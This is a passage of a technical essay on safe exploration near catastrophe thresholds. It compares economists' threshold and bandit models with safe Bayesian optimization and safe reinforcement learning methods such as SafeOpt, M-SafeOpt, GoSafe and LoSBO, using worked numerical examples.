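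The same contrast explains when small steps help. The learner in the example should not jump from 0 to 0.45, because after the first reading the boundary could still be anywhere above 0.3. If it stops at 0.3 and takes another reading, it can go on to 0.45 safely. For a planner who observes only survival, stopping would only delay the benefits, as in Diekert's reservoir.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* defines safe Bayesian optimization so that the learner receives noisy, graded readings of safety as well as performance. Some machine-learning problems offer only yes-or-no safety labels, and Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, illustrate how much the learner then loses. In their example, states lie along a line, and the learner knows that the safety function is linear. If it receives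 noisy numbers, it can fit the function and is unsure only about states close to the boundary. If it receives labels, even error-free ones, it is unsure about every state between the last it knows to be safe and the first it knows to be unsafe.

Their algorithm, SABRE, still avoids every unsafe action because, between episodes, it can ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a particular action would be safe in a state it has visited. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot could look at a picture taken at the top of the stairs and label "move forward" as unsafe. SABRE starts with one policy that it knows to be safe and looks for safe ways to reach states where it is still unsure whether an action is safe. If its list of possible safety functions is correct, it never has to take an unsafe action to learn that the action is unsafe. A planner who can learn of the threshold only through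 a catastrophe has no such oracle.

Machine-learning methods, too, have to accept some risk when failure itself is the only signal. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) assumes only a yes-or-no signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred, and its method limits the expected probability of failure rather than trying to rule it out.

A model from machine learning reproduces the economists' result about small steps. In *Learning with Abandonment*, Johari and Schmit (2018) consider a company deciding how many emails to send to a user. More emails earn more, but if the number ever exceeds the user's hidden limit, the user unsubscribes for good. Johari and Schmit prove that the company should choose one level at the start and keep to it, rather than start low and increase the number gradually. The reason is much the same as in the reservoir example. Any number that would be worth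 trying later is already worth trying at the start.

The best level x maximises r(x)[1 − F(x)], where r(x) is the reward for sending x emails. With a uniform prior and a reward equal to x, the best level is 0.5, at which the company immediately loses half of its users. With the same prior and benefit, the best level for Diekert's reservoir owner is slightly higher, about 0.56, because the owner keeps the first year's water even if the reservoir is ruined.

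The result changes if users who receive too many emails sometimes ignore them instead of unsubscribing, and the company can see this and send fewer. Johari and Schmit find that the best policy then searches in steps, moving up after a success and down after a warning, before settling on a fixed level. They also consider a limit that is redrawn each time. Surviving a level once then gives no information about whether it will be safe the next time, so past successes no longer identify a safe set. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a best level of about 0.24 in the uniform example, less than half the best level when the limit is fixed.

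### A price or a limit

The planner weighs the damage from a catastrophe against the gain from a higher stock. In SafeOpt, the user sets a maximum probability of failure, and the algorithm must stay within it however large the possible benefit. The algorithm does not use a figure for the damage.

In the example with a uniform prior, the marginal gain was 10 and the damage was 8, and the planner stopped at 0.2. A 5% allowance stops the climb at 0.05, and would do so if the gain were 20 or the damage were 1. It is possible to work out how large the damage would have to be for the planner to choose the same point. The planner stops where the gain equals the hazard rate times the damage, so

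implied damage = m(s) / λ(s), at the level s where F(s) = δ

In this example, the hazard rate at 0.05 is 1/0.95, so anyone who imposes a 5% allowance acts as if a catastrophe would cause damage of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5.

Under this allowance, a planner whose damage is really 8 gives up more than half of the possible surplus. By the earlier formula for the value of a climb, stopping at 0.05 is worth about 0.09, while stopping at 0.2 is worth 0.2. At 0.05, each extra unit of permitted risk would be worth 1.5 to this planner, so the allowance has the same effect as raising the damage from 8 to 9.5.

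The 5% allowance is too high for a planner whose damage is 12. This planner should not start, and a learner that used the full allowance would lose about 0.11 on average.

The implied damage also depends on the gain. If the gain doubles to 20, the same allowance implies a damage of 19, although the catastrophe is no worse. The implied damage depends heavily on the prior too, as three cases with a gain of 10 show: the uniform prior; a prior with F(Q) = Q² between 0 and 1, which makes low thresholds unlikely; and an exponential prior with a hazard rate of 1.

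| Prior | Highest level at 5% | Implied damage | Highest level at 1% | Implied damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| F(Q) = Q² | 0.22 | 21 | 0.10 | 49.5 |
| Exponential | 0.051 | 10 | 0.010 | 10 |

Under the uniform prior, even an allowance close to zero implies a damage of only about 10. A planner can therefore set a very strict limit on risk without estimating the harm to be very high. Under the exponential prior, both allowances imply a damage of exactly 10, the only value at which the planner is indifferent between all stopping points.

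In Lee's dose-finding trials, one number serves as both a limit and a price. The trials use a rule called escalation with overdose control, which proposes the dose at which the probability that the maximum tolerated dose lies at or below it equals a chosen value α. This is the cap F(s) = δ again, with updated beliefs in place of the original prior. The same dose also minimises the expected value of

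α · (amount below the maximum tolerated dose) + (1 − α) · (amount above it)

If the dose is already too high, which has probability F, raising it slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − α. If it is still too low, raising it reduces the loss at the rate α. The expected loss is lowest when the two effects balance, so (1 − α)F = α(1 − F), which means F = α. An α of 0.05 therefore makes one unit of overdose as bad as 19 units of underdose, and an α of 0.25 makes it as bad as three. The conversion is simpler than the planner's because the harm here grows with the size of the overdose, whereas in the planner's example the loss from a catastrophe is 8 however far the stock has passed the threshold.

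Whether a model puts a value on harm or sets a limit on it does not always depend on the field. Johari and Schmit note that the company in their model, unlike a learner in safe reinforcement learning, has no hard constraint against losing a user and only counts the lost rewards. A limit is practical because nobody needs to put a figure on a patient's pain. With graded readings, it may also have few drawbacks beyond extra trials. When survival is the only signal, however, the limit alone can determine how far exploration goes, so it is worth checking what value it implicitly places on the damage.

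### One run or each step

A 5% allowance can apply to a whole run or to each step, and the difference is large. If every step carries a 5% risk, given that the earlier ones went well, the chance of surviving twenty steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Under the uniform prior, a planner allowed a 5% risk at each step would reach about 0.64 after twenty safe steps, while one allowed a 5% risk for the whole run would stop at 0.05. To keep the total risk of twenty steps at 5%, the planner could take a risk of only about 0.26% at each step.

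The figure of 36% depends on what the 5% means. If 5% is the overall chance of a breach at each step, not conditional on earlier steps, the risk of at least one breach over twenty steps can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the breaches all happen in the same runs, for instance because one wrong assumption causes them all, and 100% if no two happen in the same run.

SafeOpt's theorem covers the whole run, but it requires a margin that widens as the number of trials grows. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also proves safety for all rounds together. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a guarantee for each round separately. Its method draws many random functions that fit the data and takes the highest and lowest values among them as bounds on the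 unknown function. The method can handle functions with sudden jumps, which a slope bound excludes. Tokmak and colleagues used it to tune the controller of a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, with no breaches.

Another kind of allowance caps the number of failures. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) lets the learner break the limits up to B times. The paper describes such problems as not safety-critical, and a budget like this makes sense only if the experiment can continue after a failure. A learner allowed several failures can cross the boundary on purpose and narrow down its location from both sides. The planner's first failure is irreversible, so only a budget of zero failures avoids catastrophe.

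Lee's simulated trials combine two of these rules. The value α applies to each proposed dose, and the trial, which has at most 45 patients, stops enrolling if the total number of severe reactions is five or more after any group of three is completed. An overdose can do lasting harm to one patient, but it does not end the search for the right dose the way crossing the planner's threshold would end the planner's search.

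### A threshold with readings

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) contains the closest machine-learning counterpart to the planner's threshold. Each choice combines a safety variable s, between 0 and 1, with other settings x. In a drug trial, s could be the dose of one drug and x the dose of another. A choice is safe if its danger, g(s, x), is at most h, and g always rises with s. Each x therefore has a single threshold in s, with safe choices below it and unsafe ones above. The learner searches for the safe choice with the highest benefit f, which need not rise with s.

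They make four main assumptions:

- The choice s = 0 is safe for every x.
- The learner gets noisy readings of both the benefit and the danger.
- The learner knows upper bounds on the complexity of f and g.
- The benefit rises by at most a for each unit of s, and the danger by at least b.

The lower limit b is the unusual one because it sets a minimum rate at which danger rises, whereas a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum. This helps to prove that distant choices are unsafe. The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, uses a and b to decide where further exploration could be worthwhile. Its safety guarantee doesn't need b, because it tries a choice only if the upper end of the interval for g is at most h or if s is 0.

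Suppose h and b are 1, a is 2, and the algorithm has certified doses up to 0.4 for some x. If the danger at 0.4 is at least 0.7, the threshold can be no higher than 0.7. If the benefit at 0.4 is at most 5, no safe dose above 0.4 can have a benefit of more than 5 + 2 × 0.3 = 5.6. If the algorithm has already found a safe combination elsewhere with a benefit of at least 6, and no dose up to 0.4 could match it, the algorithm drops this x without finding its threshold.

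Losalka and Scarlett measure success by cumulative regret, which adds up, over all trials, how far each choice fell short of the best safe one. SafeOpt's theorem concerns only the final recommendation, so a run can satisfy it after many poor trials. In a drug trial, those poor trials are patients. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T trials is at most a constant times

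(1 + a/b) · (β_f √(T γ_f) + β_g √(T γ_g))

where β_f and β_g are the margins in standard deviations, and γ_f and γ_g are the most information that T readings could give about each function. For a common smooth model, this grows little faster than √T. The average regret per trial therefore tends towards zero, and falls roughly tenfold when the number of trials rises a hundredfold.

M-SafeOpt also has a stronger benchmark than SafeOpt. It is measured against the best safe choice anywhere, rather than the best one reachable from a seed set. This is possible because every x has a safe starting point, and no unsafe doses lie between that starting point and the other safe doses for that x.

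Losalka and Scarlett also explain why some condition like b > 0 is necessary. Suppose the danger levels off just below the limit, at h − ε, before crossing it. To distinguish h − ε from h + ε, the learner needs a number of readings proportional to 1/ε², so the threshold becomes arbitrarily hard to find as ε shrinks. The planner's problem can be seen as the extreme case. If readings stay the same until the catastrophe, the danger does not rise below the threshold and then jumps, so b is zero and no Lipschitz constant is large enough.

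In simulations of a two-drug trial, M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe combinations, and its average regret fell as the trial went on. A version of SafeOpt with separate safety measures kept testing doses near the edge of the safe set, and its regret stayed higher. On a pendulum swing-up task, the two methods did about equally well when the aim was to find the single best choice.

M-SafeOpt often left part of the safe region uncertified because higher doses there could not have improved the result. The planner has a similar reason to stop at QN, the level where a higher stock brings no further gain. But M-SafeOpt has no counterpart to QE0, the lower level where the planner stops because the next step is too risky. When readings are informative, M-SafeOpt can delay each step until it is almost certainly safe, so it never has to weigh a substantial risk against the possible gain.

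### Going back

In the threshold models, the planner can usually lower the stock again, but this does not correspond to Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition because it does not undo a crossing. Liski and Salanié make the chance of having triggered a catastrophe depend on the highest level the stock has reached, which stays the same when the current stock falls. If an aquifer's users have let saltwater in by pumping too much, pumping less afterwards doesn't make the water fresh.

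The return condition protects the planner only if the state includes whether the stock has ever crossed the threshold, as well as the current stock. If the state is only the current stock, the planner can get from any level to any other, so the environment looks ergodic and every plan meets the condition, even at a required return probability of 1. Under the uniform prior, a planner who goes from 0 to 0.5 and back is certain to return to the old stock level, but has only a 50% chance of returning to a world without a catastrophe. When the state includes past crossings, a required return probability of 95% is the same as a 5% failure allowance, and it stops the planner at 0.05.

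The simplest threshold models have no equivalent of a crater with a flat floor, where the rover is unharmed but cannot leave, because a planner who has not crossed the threshold can stay at the current stock forever or return to any earlier level. The two problems are more alike when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. During the delay, the planner is in much the same position as the operator of the gas turbine in one of its supercritical states, where current readings are acceptable but damage is already inevitable. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner can still reduce the damage by lowering the stock during the delay.

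## What does caution leave unlearned?

A planner who stays at 0.2 never finds out whether 0.3 is safe, and SafeOpt never certifies a good setting that lies beyond an unsafe region. Danger explains only part of this, because a rational learner can stop learning even when nothing is dangerous. Economists knew this two years before the first threshold models.

### Learning that stops without danger

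In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated a shop choosing between prices as a player choosing between slot machines. The shop can learn how many customers will buy at a price only by charging that price. Rothschild found that even a shop following the best possible policy may never learn which price is best.

Suppose a shopkeeper knows that a low price earns 6 per customer on average. A high price earns 10 from each customer who buys, but the shopkeeper doesn't know whether 90% or 20% of customers would buy, and thinks the two equally likely. The shopkeeper values each customer's money at 0.9 times the previous customer's, so charging the low price forever is worth 60.

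Trying the high price on one customer earns 5.5 on average, which is less than 6, but the trial is worthwhile because the shop can keep the high price if it works. Even choosing a permanent price based only on the first customer's response is worth about 68. But if that customer refuses, the probability that 90% would buy drops from one half to one ninth. A second trial would earn only about 2.8 on average. Even if it showed for certain how many customers would buy, the total would be 59.8, less than the shop would earn by keeping the low price. The shop therefore returns to the low price and learns nothing more about the high one. If the high price is really better, there is still a 10% chance that the first customer refuses, and the shop then earns 6 per customer forever instead of 9.

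Part of the problem here is that every trial involves a substantial loss. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, note that this can happen whenever the learner has only a few separate options. A shop that can change its price by any amount can make the loss from each experiment as small as it likes, but McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can stop even then.

Suppose the shop knows that half of its customers buy at a price of 5, but not whether each extra unit on the price drives away 15% of all customers or 5%. If it thinks these equally likely, it expects to earn the most from the next customer by charging 5. Expected sales at that price are the same in both cases, so the shop learns nothing and keeps charging 5. If it knew the truth, it would charge about 4.17 in the first case or 7.50 in the second.

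The shop's belief can settle at even odds without starting there. If the shop gives the stronger response a probability of 60%, it charges about 4.77. A sale then raises the probability to about 61%, and a refusal lowers it to about 59%. As the probability approaches 50%, the price approaches 5 and each customer's decision provides less information, so the probability never crosses 50%. In the long run it must settle at either 50% or 100%. Bayesian updating leaves a belief unchanged on average, so the expected final probability must still be 60%, which means an 80% chance of ending at 50%. If customers actually have the weaker response, the probability is certain to end at 50%, and the shop never learns which response they have.

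This shop considers only the next customer. McLennan showed that the same thing can happen to a learner who gives some weight to the future and so values the information gained from experiments. Loertscher and McLennan extended the result to more than two possibilities, again for learners who give the future a small enough weight.

David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer asked the same question in 1988 for much more general sets of choices. *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton and colleagues, 1991) found that whether the learner reaches the true best payoff depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. In the extreme case where readings are exact and the learner knows that the payoff is a quadratic curve, three readings determine the whole curve, however close together they are, so the learner can find the peak while giving up almost no payoff.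 If the payoff can jump, as it does at a catastrophe threshold, the learner may learn nothing about one side of the jump from readings on the other.

### What the unlearned threshold is worth

In the earlier example with a uniform prior, a marginal gain of 10 and a damage of 8, the stopping rule tells the planner to rest at 0.2. From there, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, so on average it is at 0.6. If someone told the planner where it was, free of charge, the planner could raise the stock to just below it and gain, on average,

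10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4

The planner is still right not to search for the threshold. A planner who kept climbing until the catastrophe happened would collect the same 4 on average and then lose 8. A shorter search would also lose on average, though less. Going on to 0.3 and stopping there, for example, would lose about 0.06.

A risk-free survey would be valuable even if it revealed only whether the threshold is above 0.6. Half the time it would be, and the planner would go up to 0.6 and gain 4. Otherwise the planner would stay put. The survey is therefore worth 2, half as much as knowing the exact threshold. By comparison, the planner's climb from 0 to 0.2 was worth only 0.2.

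Patience makes the shop experiment more, but it doesn't change where the planner stops. A trial costs the shop a little money once, and the shop can use what it learns forever. If each customer counted for 0.99 times as much as the one before, instead of 0.9, the shop would try the high price again after one refusal. For the planner, the damage from a catastrophe also lasts forever, so patience increases the potential loss from searching along with the benefit. Suppose each unit of stock brings a permanent gain of 0.5 a year and a catastrophe causes a permanent loss of 0.4 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth 10 and the loss 8. At 1%, they are worth 50 and 40. The planner stops at 0.2 in both cases, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters, and it stays the same.

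Searching becomes more attractive if the planner can repair the damage. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) studies a pollutant whose harm depends on the current level of pollution, not on an accumulated stock. Crossing the threshold causes damage that the planner can reverse at a cost. The planner then knows that the threshold is lower than the level just tried, and can go back and continue the search from below.

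The search can still end before the manager has found the threshold. Write a for the highest level that has proved safe and b for the lowest that has caused damage, and suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between them. If a higher safe level brings a lasting gain of m per unit and each repair costs c, a small further step is worthwhile only while

b − a > c / m

With a gain of 10 and a repair cost of 1, the manager stops searching once the gap is 0.1. A manager who starts with a gap from 0 to 1 might cause damage at 0.5, try 0.25 safely, and then cause damage again at 0.375. The manager would then move up gradually from 0.25 and, if nothing happened, stop at 0.275, knowing only that the threshold lies between 0.275 and 0.375. If a repair costs 8, the search ends at a gap of 0.8, so a manager who starts from 0 and causes no damage stops at 0.2, just like the planner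 who faces an irreversible loss of 8.

Groeneveld and colleagues solve a more general version of the problem. In their calculations with more than two decisions, the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. When repairs are expensive, the manager stops at the same point whether there are two decisions or infinitely many. They measure experimentation by how much the chance to learn changes the best level of activity. Experimentation falls as the discount rate rises, but it doesn't always fall as repairs get more expensive. One likely reason is that when repairs cost almost nothing, the manager would choose a high level anyway, so the chance to learn changes little.

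### Safe regions out of reach

Safe Bayesian optimization misses some good choices for a different reason. They lie outside the reachable set, in safe regions that an unsafe region separates from the seed set.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) explores some of these regions with robots. SafeOpt chooses a setting, runs the experiment and measures the result at the end, assuming that nobody can intervene. But a robot usually takes some time to fail. If an observer can detect the failure coming and knows a policy that will still rescue the robot, the robot can safely try settings that nobody has certified as safe.

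GoSafe has three stages. In the first, it runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. In the second, it also varies the starting position, testing only combinations of position and policy that it has certified as safe. This produces a map of positions from which at least one known policy keeps the robot safe. In the third, it tries uncertified policies from a position on this map. If the robot reaches the edge of the map, GoSafe switches to a backup policy known to be safe from there. If the robot finishes without the backup, GoSafe counts the new policy as safe and returns to the first two stages to explore around it.

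An interrupted policy may have been safe, since the robot might have recovered by itself. GoSafe can therefore try the policy again if the map later grows to include the position where it intervened.

With probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe keeps the robot within its safety limits at all times. This guarantee requires an observer that monitors the robot's state and switches policies in time. It also requires that safety change at a limited rate with both the policy and the position. To guarantee that GoSafe finds the best safe policy, Baumann and colleagues also assume that this policy never takes the robot outside the largest area that GoSafe can map safely. If the best policy takes the robot outside that area, even briefly, GoSafe will keep interrupting it.

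The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep balanced. GoSafe tuned two numbers in the controller. After 20 trials in the first stage, it had found the best controller in the starting region, which is where SafeOpt would have stopped. It then spent 100 trials on the map. Most trials in the third stage ended early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. Over several runs of the whole procedure, the pole never fell. A method that only discourages failures found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

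The improvement was small for so many extra trials, although with another machine the second region might be much better than the first. A planner facing a catastrophe threshold can't use this method, because the planner gets no warning and has no backup policy that works once the threshold has been crossed.

### When to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can't choose the situations it faces. In each round, it faces a new situation and either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that its policy does some good in one familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

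The measure of success is cumulative regret, the total shortfall relative to choosing the better of the two options in each round. Regret is sublinear if the average shortfall per round tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. An agent that always commits in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

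Abstaining doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that every situation lies at distance T from the familiar one, and that the agent has to allow for two possible worlds. In one, committing always earns 1. In the other, the reward falls as steeply as it can, to 1 − LT. The agent can't tell which world it is in without committing, and its regret is

T, if it never commits and the first world is real

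at least LT − 1, if it ever commits and the second world is real

With 1,000 rounds and an L of 1, these are 1,000 and 999. Whatever the agent does, its regret in at least one of the worlds grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so Liaw and Plaut conclude that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here.

When situations come instead from one fixed distribution, they prove that a cautious algorithm does achieve sublinear regret. It draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small cells. Inside the region it commits in each cell until the results show that committing there does harm, because no single mistake there can be very large. Outside the region it always abstains. Up to a constant, its expected regret is at most

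T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the cost of never learning outside it. With one feature, the power of T in the first term is 2/3. With ten features it is 11/12, so the average shortfall shrinks very slowly.

In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, the cautious algorithm did well in all four cases that Liaw and Plaut tested. A standard bandit algorithm did very badly when extreme situations were common and committing in them was harmful. In another of the four cases, extreme situations were just as common but committing was always right. There, nearly 5% of situations fall outside the trusted region, which has a radius of about 13 with 500,000 rounds. The cautious algorithm abstains in nearly all of these situations and never learns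 that committing would have been right.

### Traps and mentors

In Liaw and Plaut's model, enough later rounds can make up for any single loss. Traps are worse, because an agent that enters one may never earn well again. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. Such an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This requirement is weak in one respect, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

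Requiring an agent to eventually do well in every possible environment is enough to doom it. Suppose the agent has pressed a button ten times and decides never to press it again. In some possible environment, everything so far would have happened the same way, but an eleventh press would bring the highest possible reward forever. To do well there, the agent has to press the button again. The same argument applies after eleven presses or a thousand, so the agent keeps trying everything. If one action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

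Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recurring chances to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call being "incapacitated." The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns close to the highest possible reward forever. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, they prove a slightly weaker result.

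One response is to give up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that can always take a reward of 0.5, or try an action that gives nothing before some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. An early trial is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step. If a trial at step 100 fails, the agent becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another trial would lower its expected reward to about 0.46 at most, so it never tries again. Like the shop, it has a small chance of missing a much better reward forever.

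Another response is to learn from someone who already knows where the traps are. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from this, and otherwise takes the actions it estimates are best. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor makes exploration safer, but Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when acting alone.

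In one experiment, Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, moved around a grid of 100 squares containing traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

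Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, start from what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions. In their model, the agent can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations. They prove that both its regret and the number of questions it asks can be sublinear, even with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. But they measure regret against the mentor's performance, so if the mentor has never discovered a better way to act, the agent can have low regret without discovering it either.

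### Three reasons for not knowing

The learner in these examples stops for one of three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

The planner at 0.2 and the shop that gives up its high price stop exploring because, given their beliefs and values, they expect to lose more than they gain by learning further. They would decide differently if they could learn the same things while giving up less, or if failure led to a smaller loss. Otherwise, making them explore further would leave them worse off on average.

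With a failure allowance of 5%, the same planner stops at 0.05, although its own estimate of the damage would justify going on to 0.2. The constraint keeps it from learning what happens between those points, and relaxing the constraint would be enough to let it continue. There may be good reasons to keep the constraint, for example if nobody trusts the damage estimate, but doing so means giving up that knowledge.

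Weak assumptions can stop a learner even when the constraint is reasonable and further exploration would be safe. In the SafeOpt example with choices 0.1 apart, a learner with exact readings and a Lipschitz constant of 2 reached 0.5. With a constant of 4 it would stop at 0.3, and with a constant of 7 it would never leave 0. All three are valid upper bounds because the true slope is 1. The learner could go further if someone justified a tighter bound. GoSafe overcomes a similar obstacle by using the robot's movements as extra evidence.

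It can be hard to tell which reason applies. Liaw and Plaut's agent does not assign probabilities to the two worlds and must meet a guarantee in both. Suppose it assigned the good world a probability of 90%. With 1,000 rounds and an L of 1, committing once, and continuing only if that went well, would earn about 800 on average, while abstaining would earn nothing. An agent that maximised its expected reward would take the risk, but one that had to limit its worst possible loss would not.

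### Does caution always reduce knowledge?

In the simplest threshold models, a bolder planner always learns at least as much about the threshold as a more cautious one. If no catastrophe follows, a larger step rules out more possible thresholds than a smaller one. If the catastrophe happens, the planner learns roughly where the threshold was, but too late to use the knowledge.

The claim fails when an accident also prevents the learner from studying other things. For example, Moldovan and Abbeel's unrestricted Mars rover got stuck and learned less than rovers with a return requirement.

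A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a rover has 100 sites to visit, half with a 2% chance of trapping it and half with an 18% chance. If it visits them in random order, it faces an average risk of 10% per visit and gets to about 10 sites before it is trapped. If it visits only the safer half, it gets to about 32 on average, about three times as many. But if it also refused the sites with a 2% risk, it would visit none.

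## When does a choice that looks safe turn out not to be?

A cautious learner gives up some knowledge for safety, but it is safe only if its assumptions are true and its observations reveal the harm it does. A false assumption can make an untried choice look safe, and if harm takes time to appear, a choice can look safe even after someone has tried it.

### A slope bound that is too low

In the example with g(x) = 0.6 − x, a slope bound of 2 kept the learner short of the boundary at 0.6. Suppose the learner instead uses a bound of 0.5, although the true slope is 1. From the first reading of 0.6 at x = 0, it concludes that g cannot reach zero before 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and it certifies everything up to that point. Half of this range is unsafe, and the next trial may fall in the unsafe half. A smaller error, such as a bound of 0.9, does less damage because the learner certifies choices only up to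 about 0.67.

The learner can discover the mistake if it happens to try a nearby choice first. A reading of 0.3 at x = 0.3 would show that g had fallen by 0.3 over a distance of 0.3, a slope of 1. SafeOpt often tries a more distant choice first because it gives priority to choices with wide intervals, and these usually lie far from earlier trials.

Two exact readings can prove that a slope bound is too low, but no finite number can prove that it is high enough, because the function may be steeper somewhere else. The learner also cannot run experiments beforehand to estimate the slope. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that those experiments would already have to be safe.

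### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

SafeOpt's guarantee also requires the confidence intervals to contain the true function. Because the margin in the original theorem is often too wide to allow any exploration, experimenters have used fixed margins instead. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that used margins of two, three and four standard deviations, and knew of no earlier one that used a valid bound.

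In one experiment, researchers generated 100 random functions of one variable and simulated 10,000 sets of noisy readings for each. On average, intervals of two standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in about 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

A missed value does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They compared the fixed margin with a newer formula that is valid but gives a narrower margin than the original. The formula requires B, an upper bound on the function's complexity. The true complexity was 10, and the formula allowed a 1% chance of failure. The last row of the table shows their algorithm, LoSBO.

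| Method | Runs with a breach, average | Runs with a breach, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

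The averages may understate the risk to a particular user. An engineer with one machine doesn't know whether its function resembles the worst of the hundred functions, on which the fixed margin led to a breach in more than a quarter of runs.

Setting B very high for safety can keep a run from starting, as happened in more than two thirds of the runs with B at 20. The right value is also hard to find. Engineers may know how fast a motor heats up, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to turn such knowledge into a value for B. Engineers also can't adjust B by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

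These rates come from simulated functions, so they do not measure how often a real drone or patient would come to harm. But the drone and Mars rover experiments described earlier also used fixed margins. Their clean safety records are encouraging, though the theorems do not guarantee the same result on other machines.

### Judging safety without the Gaussian process

LoSBO, which stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, does not use the Gaussian process to judge safety. It needs a slope bound L and an upper limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a reading y at x, it certifies a new choice x′ if

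y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) on the way to x′, so the value at x′ is at least h. If L and E are valid, every trial is certain, not just very likely, to be safe. The Gaussian process still helps decide which certified choice to try next, and users can adjust its margins freely without affecting safety.

In the tests, LoSBO had no breaches and the best final score, even though the researchers had given the formula-based version the correct value of B. LoSBO loses one part of SafeOpt's theorem, the guarantee of eventually finding a near-optimal reachable choice. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they found none. Their variant LoS-GP-UCB does not need a finite list of choices, and they ran it on problems with up to ten variables.

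LoSBO is still vulnerable to a wrong slope bound. In the example with g(x) = 0.6 − x, suppose E is 0.05 and the first reading is 0.6. LoSBO certifies choices up to 0.275 with L at 2, but up to 1.1 with L at 0.5, which is well past the boundary. The argument for relying on L and E is that they have a physical meaning. An engineer can say how much a temperature might rise for each extra unit of fuel, or how far a sensor might be wrong, and a colleague can dispute the figure.

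### What other methods still assume

The limit E is an assumption, and many sensors have no obvious limit on their errors. Radar readings, for example, occasionally contain very large errors, whose size may depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses simulation to set the limit in such cases. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many random errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its limit. The number of draws depends on how often real errors may exceed the limit and how confident the user wants to be that they won't exceed it more often. If errors may exceed the limit 10% of the time and the required confidence is 99.9%, the formula for a single function requires 71 draws before the first trial and 158 before the hundredth.

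In a simulated test with this kind of noise, a standard safe method made unsafe choices and the new one did not. The new method still requires a noise model accurate enough to sample from, a safe seed set, and the complexity figure that Fiedler and colleagues consider very hard to obtain. In the experiments, the researchers simply set that figure to 1.

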